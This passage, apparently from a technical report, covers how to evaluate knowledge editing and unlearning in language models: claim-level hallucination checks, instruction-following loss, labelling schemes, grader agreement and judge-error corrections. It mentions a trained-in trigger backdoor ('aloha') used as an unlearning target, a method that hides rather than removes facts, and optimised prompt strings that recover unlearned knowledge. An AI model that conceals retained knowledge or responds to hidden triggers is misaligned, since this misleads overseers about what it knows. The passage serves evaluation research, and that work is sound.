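Tiwary and colleagues' method for hiding deletions could have the same effect. The original model drafts an answer, and the method rejects the draft if its probability differs too much between the original and unlearned models. The method then blocks the words in the rejected draft, and the original model generates another. If "1953" is rejected, the next draft might well be "1952". The method also keeps the original model in use, so it hides the fact without removing it.

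The best replacement depends on why the developer wants the fact removed. For dangerous instructions, an obvious refusal does little harm, because revealing that the model won't help doesn't compromise anyone's privacy. For facts about a private person, a refusal is still safer than an invented answer, but it should match the model's replies about people it knows nothing about. A tester can check this by mixing questions about removed people with questions about invented ones and seeing whether an outsider can tell the two groups apart from the answers.

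### Inventions around an edited fact

Many editing tests require a false answer, so a false answer isn't necessarily a hallucination. If a model was edited to answer 1955, then 1955 is the intended output. Hallucinations are false or unsupported claims beyond the requested edit, such as the text from Meng and colleagues' edited model that credited Pierre Curie with a vaccine.

Suppose the edited model writes that Watson and Crick discovered the double helix at the Halden Institute in 1955, seven years before the Nobel Prize for it, and published the result in the journal *Science*. A grader could sort the claims as follows.

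| Claim | Status | Hallucination caused by the edit? |
|---|---|---|
| The discovery took place in 1955 | Requested by the edit | No |
| It came seven years before the Nobel Prize | Follows from the edit | No |
| Watson and Crick made it | True, and the unchanged model agrees | No |
| They worked at the Halden Institute | False and new | Yes |
| *Science* published the result | False, but the unchanged model made the same error | No |

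A claim such as "Nature published it in April 1955" is harder to classify, because the edit rules out the real publication date without supplying another. Graders should label such claims separately, since they fill a gap that the edit created, unlike the mention of the Halden Institute.

### Why stable TruthfulQA scores say little

The TruthfulQA scores in Luo and colleagues' test stayed at about 76%, but they probably would have done so even if every answer about the double helix had named an invented institute.

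TruthfulQA covers common falsehoods, such as the idea that swallowing watermelon seeds is harmful. A model could learn to reject that myth during its original training and still reject it after an edit about DNA. Inventing details, such as a nonexistent Halden Institute, is a different kind of error because the model isn't repeating something people already believe. TruthfulQA's questions are also not about the edited subject.

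The stable scores show that the changes didn't make the models noticeably more likely to repeat common misconceptions, but they don't support the low hallucination figures in Luo and colleagues' failure table.

### Checking answers claim by claim

A direct test compares the changed model's claims with the unchanged model's on the same prompts:

1. Ask both models open-ended questions about the target, related facts and unrelated facts, and collect several answers to each.
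2. Split every answer into claims small enough to check one at a time.
3. Set aside the claims that the edit requested and those that follow from it.
4. Check the remaining claims against reliable sources, and label each one true, false or impossible to verify.
5. For each false or unverifiable claim from the changed model, look for it in the unchanged model's answers. If it isn't there, ask the unchanged model about it directly.

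The last step matters because a model's answer doesn't include every claim the model would make if asked directly. The unchanged model might also give *Science* as the publisher of the discovery when asked, but leave it out of a short answer, and the error would then look new.

Sampling causes a similar problem, since even an unchanged model may invent different details each time it answers. The tester therefore has to count unsupported claims in both sets of answers. For $n$ prompts, with one answer per prompt from each model, the increase per answer is

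$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_{\theta'}(i)-h_{\theta}(i)\big),$$

where $h_{\theta'}(i)$ is the number of false or unverifiable claims in the changed model's answer to prompt $i$, leaving out those set aside in step 3, and $h_{\theta}(i)$ is the number in the unchanged model's answer.

The length of the answers affects the increase in unsupported claims per answer. If the unchanged model makes 40 unsupported claims in 100 answers and the edited model makes 70 in another 100, the increase is 0.3 per answer. But if the first set of answers contains 400 claims in total and the second contains 700, 10% of the claims are unsupported in both sets, and the increase comes from the edited model making more claims overall. Testers should report both the increase per answer and the percentage of claims that are unsupported.

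The same check applies after unlearning, except that no requested falsehood has to be excluded, so any invented date for the double helix counts as an unsupported claim. Refusals and unreadable text contain few or no claims, so a badly damaged model could appear to hallucinate less than before. The count of unsupported claims is therefore meaningful only alongside the number of readable answers that attempted the question.

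## Loss of instruction following

Instruction-following loss means that the changed model meets fewer of a prompt's stated requirements than the unchanged model, with its factual knowledge held constant. For example, if a user asks for an account of the double helix's discovery in at most two sentences and the changed model writes five readable, accurate ones, it has kept its knowledge but exceeded the limit.

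To keep knowledge out of the score, testers need requirements that they can check without knowing whether the answer is true.

| Requirement | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "Answer in at most two sentences" | Count the sentences |
| Format | "Use a numbered list" | Look for the numbers |
| Language | "Answer in Spanish" | Run a language detector |
| Number of items | "Name three scientists" | Count the names, right or wrong |
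| Staying on the question | "Explain why the discovery mattered to medicine" | Read each sentence for relevance, ignoring its truth |

A model that names three people who never worked on DNA has followed the instruction to give three names but made a factual error. Only the last row needs a reader's judgement, and it overlaps with the topicality measure in Rosati and colleagues' list.

Luo and colleagues' examples of this failure, such as being unable to explain DNA replication, could equally be losses of knowledge or reasoning. Their history example, a model that struggles to put events in order, could even be a correct result of the edit. If the edit moves the Declaration of Independence from 1776 to 1777, the model should place it after the Battle of Trenton in December 1776. A grader using the real dates would mark that order as wrong.

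A better test would be to give the model a passage about DNA replication and ask it to rewrite the passage as exactly four numbered steps. The passage contains the biology the model needs, so an answer with six steps would be a failure to follow the instruction.

### The drop in judged accuracy

The main evidence from Luo and colleagues is that accuracy fell when an LLM judge scored open answers, from 63.0% to 48.6% for editing and from 62.9% to 49.1% for unlearning. The higher figures, which they label "original", are more likely the changed model's scores on multiple-choice questions than the original model's scores.

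The chart's "original" curves probably show scores after editing and unlearning, because they have a value for each number of training examples, whereas an unchanged model would have a single score. The paper's similar charts use "original" for the ordinary version of a test, as opposed to a version with misleading questions or written reasoning. The value also fits Llama-3-8B's MMLU scores after root-level edits, which average 63.0% at every training size. For the test with misleading questions, the appendix defines "original accuracy" as accuracy on standard questions about the edited subject, but that definition doesn't seem to fit this chart, because Llama-3-8B scored only 4% to 42% on those questions after editing. The paper doesn't name the model behind the judged scores, so the link to Llama-3-8B is an inference.

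If the inference is right, the two figures come from different test formats, and the format alone could explain most of the drop. A model that knows the answers to a share $k$ of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score

$$k + 0.25\,(1-k).$$

Setting this equal to 0.63 gives $k \approx 0.51$. Without options to guess from, the same model would answer about 51% correctly, so the loss of lucky guesses would account for about 12 points of the 14-point drop after editing. This assumes that the judge scored open versions of the same questions, which the paper doesn't specify. Many MMLU questions also make little sense without their options, because they begin with "Which of the following".

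The standard deviation of the judged scores was only 0.12 points for editing and 0.10 for unlearning, apparently across training sizes from one example to 10,000. Damage from editing or unlearning would probably have grown with more training, while an effect of the format would have stayed the same.

The unchanged model's score on the same open questions would show how much of the drop the changes caused. If it also scored about 49%, they caused none of the drop, and if it scored 60%, they caused about 11 points of it. Even then, the score would only show a loss of accuracy, and an answer can be accurate without meeting the prompt's requirements. Luo and colleagues conclude that unlearning preserves instruction following better than editing does, but they base this on a half-point difference in a score that doesn't measure instruction following.

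### Tests with checkable instructions

IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, comes much closer to the definition. Its 541 prompts contain requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length, a keyword or a format. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts for which the model meets every requirement, and the instruction-level score is the share of individual requirements it meets. Unlike strict scoring, loose scoring allows small departures, such as an introductory line before the answer.

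*RapidUn* (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025) reports IFEval scores before and after unlearning. The starting model was a Llama-3-8B trained on contaminated data, in which about 10% of the prompts contained a trigger, such as the word "aloha", and had an irrelevant science-fiction answer. The experiments tried to remove this behaviour using about 40 of the contaminated examples and 120 clean ones. The table gives the scores for gradient difference (called GA in the paper) and two methods that weight some examples more than others. LoReUn bases the weights on the model's prediction error, and RapidUn on each example's estimated influence on the others.

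| Model | Prompts, strict (%) | Instructions, strict (%) | Prompts, loose (%) | Instructions, loose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 68 | 79 | 74 | 84 |
| Gradient difference | 62 | 70 | 66 | 76 |
| LoReUn | 63 | 75 | 68 | 81 |
| RapidUn | 62 | 76 | 68 | 83 |

Every score fell by 1 to 9 points. The strict prompt-level score fell by 5 or 6 points with all three methods. For two independent scores on 541 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so a single fall of this size is suggestive but not conclusive. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would be more precise. The instruction-level scores differ more between methods. Under strict scoring, they fell by 9 points with gradient difference and by 3 with RapidUn.

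These figures may not apply to removing a fact, because the experiment removed a habit of giving irrelevant answers. The starting model had already learned that habit, so its score of 68% could be lower than the original Llama model's. The forgetting itself may also not have caused the loss, since any further training on a small set of answers can change how a model writes. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the clean examples alone for their main experiment, but they don't report its IFEval score.

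In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) compared two unlearned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They used SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, for one. For the other, they added a training term that pushes the model's activations for forget-set text away from those for retain-set text.

| Measure | SimNPO (%) | SimNPO with the added term (%) |
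|---|---|---|
| Prompts, strict | 48.2 | 48.6 |
| Prompts, loose | 57.5 | 55.5 |
| Instructions, strict | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| Instructions, loose | 69.1 | 68.0 |

The prompt-level differences are well within what chance would produce. They show that the added term did little harm to instruction following, but they can't show how much harm unlearning itself did, because both models had unlearned the same authors. Measuring that would require the same model's score before unlearning.

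IFEval can miss a failure to follow instructions on the topic that a developer changed. On the forget questions, the added term made the answers much less coherent. A classifier's average probability that the text was clean fell from 0.87 to 0.59. IFEval scores barely changed, because IFEval's prompts have nothing to do with the removed authors.

Neither experiment included an edited model. Huang and colleagues provide the nearest evidence for editing. They found that a model's reasoning usually kept to the required format after IKE but never did after fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE. This suggests that changing the weights damaged the model's ability to follow a format. But the finding covers only one requirement, and a model that outputs garbled text would fail it too. Running IFEval on a model before and after a ROME or AlphaEdit edit would be a more direct test.

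### Quality on everyday requests

Peleg and colleagues compared answer quality on everyday requests from a set called AlpacaEval. The judge compared 100 pairs of answers for each unlearned model, and a rating of 50% means equal quality. The researchers also calculated a variety score, which falls when a model repeats itself, from the two- and three-word sequences in the answers to 500 requests.

The next table shows what happened when they unlearned the Challenger disaster at different learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

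| Method and learning rate | Facts revealed (%) | MMLU (%) | Variety score | Quality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 58.0 | 752 | 50 by definition |
| NPO, $5\times10^{-6}$ | 44 | 56.2 | 725 | 44.9 |
| NPO, $2\times10^{-5}$ | 4 | 54.0 | 209 | 9.4 |
| PDU, $1\times10^{-6}$ | 100 | 58.3 | 734 | 49.0 |
| PDU, $5\times10^{-6}$ | 20 | 57.9 | 362 | 21.5 |
| JensUn++, $3\times10^{-6}$ | 0 | 57.6 | 742 | 46.5 |

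At the higher rate, PDU left the MMLU score within 0.1 points of the unchanged model's, but the quality rating fell to 21.5%. NPO lost only four points on MMLU at its higher rate, but its answers became so repetitive that the judge hardly ever preferred them. As in Ko and colleagues' tests, most of the damage did not show up in the MMLU scores.

Peleg and colleagues chose milder settings for their main comparison. After all four topics, the Llama model's variety score was 728 with JensUn++ and 600 with NPO. The quality ratings were 48.5% for JensUn++ and 37.5% for NPO. With 100 comparisons, the sampling error of a rating is about 5 points, so the JensUn++ rating is indistinguishable from 50%, but the NPO rating is clearly lower. The methods rank differently on Mistral, where NPO had the highest quality rating (46.4%) and JensUn the lowest (40.3%).

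Small differences in these ratings mean little, because people disagreed about which answers were better. The people who checked the judge's gibberish labels also compared pairs of answers. Three of them rated each ordinary pair, and all three agreed on only 54% of these pairs. Overall, they rated the unlearned models slightly lower than the judge did, at 44.1% against 47.3%, but they rated JensUn++ higher than the judge did and PDU lower.

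A low quality rating doesn't show which requirement the model failed to meet, if any. The judge may prefer a livelier answer to a dull one that follows the prompt exactly. But a model that keeps repeating a phrase will probably also break length limits, so a steep fall in variety is a good reason to test instruction following directly.

### Separating lost knowledge from lost compliance

A two-by-two design can separate the causes. The tester asks the changed and unchanged models the same questions, once plainly and once with an added requirement, such as a length limit. A grader scores all four sets of answers for factual correctness, ignoring the requirement. A program counts how many answers in each set meet the requirement, including the answers to plain prompts, because some of those will be short enough anyway.

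Let $r_\theta$ be the share of the unchanged model's answers that meet the requirement and $r_{\theta'}$ the changed model's share. The loss of compliance is

$$L = \big(r_{\theta}^{\text{stated}} - r_{\theta}^{\text{plain}}\big) - \big(r_{\theta'}^{\text{stated}} - r_{\theta'}^{\text{plain}}\big).$$

Each bracket measures how much difference stating the requirement makes. If the changed model responds to the requirement as strongly as the unchanged one, $L$ is zero.

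In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, models A and B are two edited versions of the same model. A tester asks each one 100 questions about genetics, then repeats the questions with a limit of two sentences per answer.

| Model | Correct, plain | Correct, limit stated | Within two sentences, plain | Within two sentences, limit stated | Correct and within the stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
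| Unchanged | 80 | 78 | 10 | 90 | 70 |
| Model A | 55 | 54 | 10 | 89 | 48 |
| Model B | 79 | 77 | 12 | 62 | 48 |

The last column assumes that correct answers are no more likely than wrong ones to meet the limit. A judge who credits only answers that are both correct and short enough would score both edited models at 48, down from 70. But Model A has lost knowledge. It gives 25 fewer correct answers to the plain questions, and its $L$ is only 1 point. Model B gives almost as many correct answers as before, but its $L$ is 30 points.

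The design can also reveal a model that struggles to answer correctly while following the limit. Its accuracy would hold up on the plain questions but fall when the tester added it.

The questions should cover both the changed topic and unrelated ones, because a model may ignore instructions only on the changed topic. Testers should also use several kinds of instruction, because a model that still writes numbered lists when asked may no longer be following length limits.

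### Refusal and inability

A model that declines to answer may still be able to follow the instruction. Suppose an unlearned model refuses 20 of the 100 questions, each in a single sentence, and keeps to the two-sentence limit in 72 of the other 80. Its compliance is 72% if refusals count as failures and 92% if the program treats them as short answers. Among the questions it tried to answer, compliance is 90%, the same as the unchanged model's, so it can still keep to the limit as well as before. The tester should report the number of refusals alongside this figure, because a model that refused 99 questions and kept to the limit on the remaining one would score 100%.

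Whether a refusal counts as following an instruction also depends on the instruction. For example, the one-sentence refusal that JensUn++ teaches meets a length limit but doesn't satisfy a request for three names.

When a model refuses a request, the tester can supply the facts to find out whether the model could have followed the instruction. For example, if the model refuses to describe the discovery of the double helix in two sentences, the tester can give it a paragraph on the subject and ask for a two-sentence summary. A two-sentence reply shows that the model can follow the instruction on that topic, while a five-sentence reply shows that it has trouble with the length limit. If the model refuses again, the tester can make the same request with a paragraph on an unrelated topic, such as Peru, to see whether the original topic triggers the refusal.

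## Assigning answers to categories and checking the result

A coding scheme is a set of written rules for turning answers into labels that a tester can count. This section again uses the example of the edit that changes the date of the double helix's discovery from 1953 to 1955. The same steps apply to other edits and, with one adjustment, to unlearning.

### Preparing the questions

The tester has three jobs to do before changing the model:

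1. Work out the answer to every question twice, once with 1953 and once with 1955, and use the two answers to decide the question's scope.
2. Write down any requirement in the prompt, such as a two-sentence limit, and how to check it.
3. Ask the unchanged model each question several times and record its answers.

Fixing the scope first stops the tester from choosing one that suits the result. A tester who hopes the method works might otherwise count a changed answer as a correct consequence.

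Every question now has an old answer and a new answer. For the target question they are 1953 and 1955, and for the question about the gap before the Nobel Prize they are nine years and seven years. For an independent question, such as the capital of Peru, both are the unchanged model's usual answer. If the unchanged model answers a question differently each time, a different answer after the edit is weak evidence that the edit changed anything. The tester should drop such a question or compare how often each answer appears before and after the edit.

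### Labelling each answer

Graders then give each answer five separate yes-or-no labels:

- **Readable:** the text makes sense as language, whether or not it is true.
- **Old answer:** the text asserts the old answer or gives it away.
- **New answer:** the text asserts the new answer.
- **False claims added:** apart from its reply to the question, the text makes a false or unsupported claim that the edit didn't request and the unchanged model doesn't make.
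- **Requirements met:** the text does what the prompt asked for in length, format and so on.

A single score can't replace these labels. Ye and colleagues told their LLM judge to give 0 out of 5 to an answer that uses the old fact, rejects the new fact or is empty. These scores are enough to measure how often an edit works, but a zero could mean under-forgetting or a model that has stopped answering.

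Graders shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. Mixing in answers from the unchanged model provides both a control and a check on the graders. The unchanged model should almost never date the double helix to 1955, so if graders often label its answers as giving that date, they are probably making mistakes.

### From labels to failures

The old-answer and new-answer labels, combined with the question's scope, identify five of the failures.

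| Scope | Old answer only | New answer only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target fact | Under-forgetting | Success | Under-forgetting and contradiction | Failed edit |
| Entailed fact | Missed consequence | Success | Missed consequence and contradiction | Wrong consequence |
| Related independent fact | Not possible | Not possible | Success | Over-spreading |
| Unrelated fact | Not possible | Not possible | Success | Knowledge drift, if the old answer was correct |

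In the last two rows, the old and new answers are identical. After unlearning, there is no new answer. If the model still gives the old answer to a target or entailed question, that is under-forgetting, while "neither" counts as successfully preventing disclosure.

The other three labels (unreadable text, hallucination and instruction-following loss) work the same way in every row. An added false claim is a hallucination. A missed requirement counts towards instruction-following loss if the unchanged model met it, though the two-by-two design described earlier is still necessary to rule out lost knowledge as the cause. An answer can have several failures at once, but an unreadable answer to an independent question shouldn't also count as over-spreading or drift, since the model hasn't given a different answer.

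Here are four invented answers from an edited model. The first two respond to "Explain in at most two sentences how and when scientists discovered the double helix."

1. "Watson and Crick discovered it in 1955 by building models. They announced it in April 1953."
2. "Watson and Crick worked it out in 1955 at the Halden Institute."
3. Asked for the number of years between the discovery and the 1962 Nobel Prize, in one sentence: "The prize came nine years later. Watson, Crick and Maurice Wilkins shared it."
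4. Asked who discovered the double helix, names only: "Linus Pauling."

| Answer | Scope | Readable | Old answer | New answer | False claims added | Requirements met | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Under-forgetting, contradiction |
| 2 | Target | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hallucination |
| 3 | Entailed | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Missed consequence, instruction-following loss |
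| 4 | Related independent | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Over-spreading |

The answer "Pauling" is false, but it is the model's reply to the question, so it counts only as over-spreading and not also as a hallucination. Without this rule, every wrong answer would be counted twice.

The table omits a contradiction between answer 2, which dates the discovery to 1955, and answer 3, which implies 1953. To find such conflicts, the tester has to compare the answers about each fact after labelling them.

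The rate for each failure type also needs its own denominator. Only questions about independent facts can show over-spreading or drift, so the rates for these two failures should be calculated over those questions rather than all questions. Luo and colleagues' failure table is hard to interpret largely because it doesn't give these denominators.

### Establishing what the model knew

A label such as "under-forgetting" makes sense only if the model gave the old answer before the change, so the tester has to confirm this first. The old answer is the wrong one if the change is meant to correct an error, and the right one if the change is a deliberately false edit or unlearning.

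*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that many older evaluations didn't check whether the model got the questions wrong before editing. Before any edit, Llama2-7B already answered 37% of the questions correctly on zsRE, 47% on a set of recent Wikidata facts and 61% on WikiBio, a set of biographies. The team therefore built HalluEditBench, which tests each model only on questions it gets wrong before editing. They started from 143,557 Wikidata triples, removed those with more than one correct answer, and found between 12,619 and 14,366 errors for each of three models. They used about 2,000 of these errors per model in the test.

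One form of fine-tuning scored almost 100% on the older sets, but on HalluEditBench it corrected only about 60% of the errors made by Llama2-7B and by a Mistral model. These models are old now, but the problem doesn't depend on the model, because any test that includes facts a model already knows will count them as successful edits.

Checking one question isn't enough, because models that answered the original question wrongly sometimes answered correctly when Huang and colleagues reworded it, reversed it or offered options. GRACE had the best scores on the original questions but did worse than the unedited model on the other forms. A tester would need the unedited model's scores on those forms to notice this.

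The scoring method also affects how much a model seems to know. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, tested an unedited GPT-J on zsRE. It scored 27.8% with teacher forcing but 6.6% when it wrote its own answers. Some of the prior knowledge reported in older evaluations may therefore come from tokens the model could guess after seeing the earlier part of the correct answer. The prior-knowledge check should use the same format as the test.

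### Tests that supply the answer

A test can also put knowledge into the model. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined a kind of test in which a program searches for a string of text that, placed before a question, makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Researchers usually treat success as proof that the knowledge survived. The string in one well-known test was 100 tokens long, from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could hold up to

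$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}.$$

The test set had about 1,300 four-option questions, and the unlearned model got about 55% right. Specifying that many answers takes about $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430$ bits, so the string could in principle have encoded all of them.

That is only an upper limit on what the string could contain. The search used fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how it could have encoded answers to the other 1,290. A second experiment is more persuasive. Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used that model and seven of the questions to find a string. Placed before the questions, the string raised the accuracy of the original Llama model, without this training, from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried information about the answers, or it may have helped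 the model use knowledge it already had. Repeating the search with a model that had never seen the test questions would help to separate the two explanations.

Further training can have the same effect. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5 on up to 500 of them. Microsoft released Phi-1.5 before TOFU existed, so its original training data can't have included these authors. Its accuracy still rose on held-out questions, which the researchers describe as about different people. The model had presumably learned how such questions work, or patterns in the wrong options.

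This weakens any test that retrains an unlearned model and counts the facts that return, as Peleg and colleagues did with SUITE. They used written answers, which leave less room for lucky guesses than multiple choice does, but the best control is to give the same training to a model that never learned the facts. If that model improves as much as the unlearned one, the improvement isn't evidence that the facts survived unlearning.

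Feng and colleagues propose that evaluations should add as little information as possible, and that researchers should state how much they allow. For ordinary open questions, this means leaving both dates out of the prompt, because asking "Was it 1953 or 1955?" gives the model the old answer even if the edit had removed it completely.

### Verdicts that change with the format

Feng and colleagues' other principle is to test a model in the ways people will use it. With the optimised string in front of the questions, the model's accuracy on hazardous biology was 53.9% when they took the most probable letter as its answer, but 26.3% when they checked what it wrote.

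Guessing accounts for some of this gap. A model that knew 26.3% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 45% when choosing letters. That explains about 18 of the 28 points, assuming the model had no options to guess from when it wrote its answers. The string may account for the other 10 points, if it improved the model's choice of letters but not its written answers.

The answer format can even reverse a comparison between methods. Feng and colleagues also measured how short a prompt could be and still produce the right answer, reasoning that a memorised answer needs little prompting. When the answers were letters, models unlearned with RMU and NPO both produced fewer right answers from short prompts than the original model. When the answers were written out, RMU still produced fewer on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to produce more.

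Pohl and colleagues found a similar reversal for editing. On CounterFact, MEMIT ranked first among four editors for GPT-J when the researchers compared the probabilities of the old and new answers (86.6%). It ranked third when GPT-J wrote the answer and the researchers searched the text for the new fact (46.2%). The second ranking is more relevant to what users will read.

### Agreement between graders

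If two careful graders apply the same rules and often disagree, the counts depend on who did the labelling. The percentage of matching labels is a poor measure of agreement when a failure is rare. Suppose two graders check 100 answers for hallucination. They agree that 5 contain one and 85 don't, and they disagree on the other 10. Their labels match on 90% of the answers, but mostly because hallucinations are uncommon.

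Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels among the answers. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. In the example, the graders used 20 yes labels and 180 no labels, so two labels drawn at random would differ with probability

$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 20 \times 180}{200 \times 199} \approx 0.181 .$$

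The observed disagreement is 0.10, so $\alpha = 1 - 0.10/0.181 \approx 0.45$. The measure also works with more than two graders and with missing labels. For rating scales, it can give more weight to a disagreement between 1 and 7 than to one between 6 and 7. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed it, advised researchers to aim for a value of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between about 0.67 and 0.8.

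Rosati and colleagues measured agreement for two ways of grading the same kind of text. One was a survey in which students rated articles from 1 to 7. Alpha was about 0.3 at first and 0.348 after new volunteers replaced some of the raters. The replacements probably inflated the second figure, since low agreement with the other raters was one of the reasons for replacing someone. Agreement varied by question and was 0.55 for edit consistency.

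In the other task, graders read an article and a single claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome", and decided whether the article supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. They also highlighted the sentences that justified their choice. Alpha was 0.63 on a trial set of 186 article-claim pairs and 0.65 on the remaining 540.

| Task | Graders | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 7, all questions | Student volunteers | 0.35 |
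| Ratings from 1 to 7, edit consistency only | Student volunteers | 0.55 |
| Claim labels, trial set | Four of the researchers | 0.63 |
| Claim labels, main set | Four of the researchers, in pairs | 0.65 |

Graders probably agree more easily on narrow questions about one claim than on a general rating, which is a reason to use yes-or-no labels. But the graders differed as well as the tasks, and the researchers would be expected to agree more than volunteers because they had written the guidelines. Even 0.65 is just below Krippendorff's lower limit.

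A tester should calculate alpha for each label separately. Graders may agree almost perfectly on whether a text is readable but much less on whether it adds false claims, and an average would hide the lower agreement. When graders disagree, they should discuss the answer, improve the written rule and label a new set of answers, because agreement on answers they have already discussed doesn't show whether the rule works.

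### Comparing judges and string matching with people

People can't read tens of thousands of answers, so testers rely on programs. The simplest method is string matching, which searches the text for the expected words. Pohl and colleagues had people grade 200 test examples and compared their grades with those from string matching and two LLM judges. The table gives the percentage of 24-token answers on which each method agreed with people.

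| Test set | String matching (%) | Qwen2.5 judge, 32 billion weights (%) | Mistral judge, 7 billion weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 88.2 | 90.3 | 62.5 |
| CounterFact | 91.7 | 95.5 | 64.7 |
| MQuAKE | 89.7 | 89.7 | 65.4 |
| RippleEdits | 89.6 | 90.3 | 75.7 |

The larger judge was at most four points better than string matching, and the smaller one was much worse than both. Readers therefore can't tell much about the quality of LLM grading unless the tester names the judge and reports how its grades compare with people's. Both judges date from 2024, and current models may do better.

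String matching sometimes accepted the expected word in an unrelated statement and sometimes missed a correct answer at first. One prompt asked where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, and the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament and, in a separate sentence, that he was born in Rome, which the program accepted. Another answer correctly began with "Lithium", but the program missed this because of the capital letter and only found a match later. False matches became more common once answers were longer than about 30 tokens. They also favoured one of the four editors, which seemed to improve with longer answers mainly because its texts produced more accidental matches.

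People and judges in this study assessed only the first answer in each text. The figures therefore apply to the new-answer label and don't measure whether a judge would notice an old date in the next sentence.

Ye and colleagues compared scores from their judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with human ratings of 100 answers from edited models. The correlation was 0.884 for use of the new fact and 0.861 for fluency, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The average scores for use of the new fact were also close, at 3.21 from the judge and 3.17 from people.

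These results are encouraging, but a correlation between scores doesn't establish agreement on categories. In Ye and colleagues' ROME results for one model, about four-fifths of the answers scored either 0 or 5. If the checked sample was similar, a judge could get a high correlation by separating clear successes from clear failures, even if it handled the mixed answers badly. Contradictions are most likely to be among those mixed answers. A tester who wants to count categories should compare category labels separately for each type of failure.

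### Correcting for a judge's errors

Two numbers describe how a judge performs on a given failure. Sensitivity $s$ is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity $c$ is the share of sound answers that it leaves unflagged. If the true failure rate is $p$, the judge will flag a share

$$q = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

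$$p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 22% of answers, the rate in the failure table for lost instruction following after editing. The corrected rate is $(0.22 - 0.10)/0.70 \approx 17\%$. The table's rate for hallucination after editing is 5%. If a judge with the same sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95 produced that figure, the corrected rate would be $(0.05 - 0.05)/0.75 = 0$, so all the flagged answers could be false alarms and the figure would not be evidence of hallucination.

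An overall accuracy figure, like those in the table of judges, can't go into this formula. If only 5% of answers contain a hallucination, a judge that never flags anything is 95% accurate but has zero sensitivity.

The same correction applies to a comparison with the unchanged model. If the judge is equally reliable on both models' answers, then

$$p' - p = \frac{q' - q}{s + c - 1},$$

where $p'$ and $q'$ are the true and observed rates for the changed model. The false alarms cancel out, and the true increase is larger than the observed one. An observed rise from 12% to 22% would be a true rise of about 14 points with the judge from the first example. The assumption may fail if editing damages the text, because a judge that works well on fluent answers may misread broken ones.

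The judge's error rates are also estimates. If people confirm that 100 answers are sound and the judge flags 5 of them, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and flags 5% of all the answers in a test, a false-alarm rate of 2% implies that nearly 4% of the answers are real failures. With a rate of 11%, the formula gives a negative number, which the tester should read as zero. When failures are rare, most of the human grading should therefore go to answers that look sound. Estimating sensitivity also takes a reasonable number of real failures, which a small random sample may not contain.

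### How many questions are enough

Correcting for the judge doesn't help if there are too few answers. Luo and colleagues' tests on the edited topic seem to have had only 24 questions each, so a score of 25% would mean 6 correct answers. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent answers, the Wilson interval, a common choice for small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

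with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 6 out of 24, this gives about 12% to 45%.

That range covers most of the differences in one of Luo and colleagues' comparisons. After ten training examples, editing scored 25% on Llama-3-8B, while unlearning and LoRA fine-tuning each scored 16.7%. They conclude that editing is efficient with little data, but these scores correspond to 6 and 4 correct answers out of 24. They also call LoRA unstable because its score sometimes dropped to 12.5%, which would be 3 correct answers.

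Estimating a rate near 25% to within 5 percentage points takes about 290 independent answers. If there are no failures in $n$ answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, which is roughly 12% for 24 answers and 3% for 100.

Answers about the same fact aren't independent, so fifteen paraphrases of the question about the double helix provide much less evidence about a method in general than fifteen questions about different edits. Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, had four questions for each fact and accounted for this with a bootstrap over facts. A bootstrap resamples the data many times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. Because they drew whole facts instead of single questions, the spread of the results reflects how much the facts differ from one another.

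### Comparing the same questions before and after

When both models answer the same questions, only the questions whose result changed show whether accuracy rose or fell. Suppose a tester asks 50 unrelated questions, and the edited model loses 9 correct answers and gains 3. The net loss is 6 correct answers, so accuracy falls by 12 percentage points.

McNemar's test asks how surprising this would be if losses and gains were equally likely. In that case the 12 changed answers behave like 12 coin tosses, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3, in either direction, is

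$$2 \sum_{k=9}^{12} \binom{12}{k}\frac{1}{2^{12}} = 2 \times \frac{299}{4096} \approx 0.15 .$$

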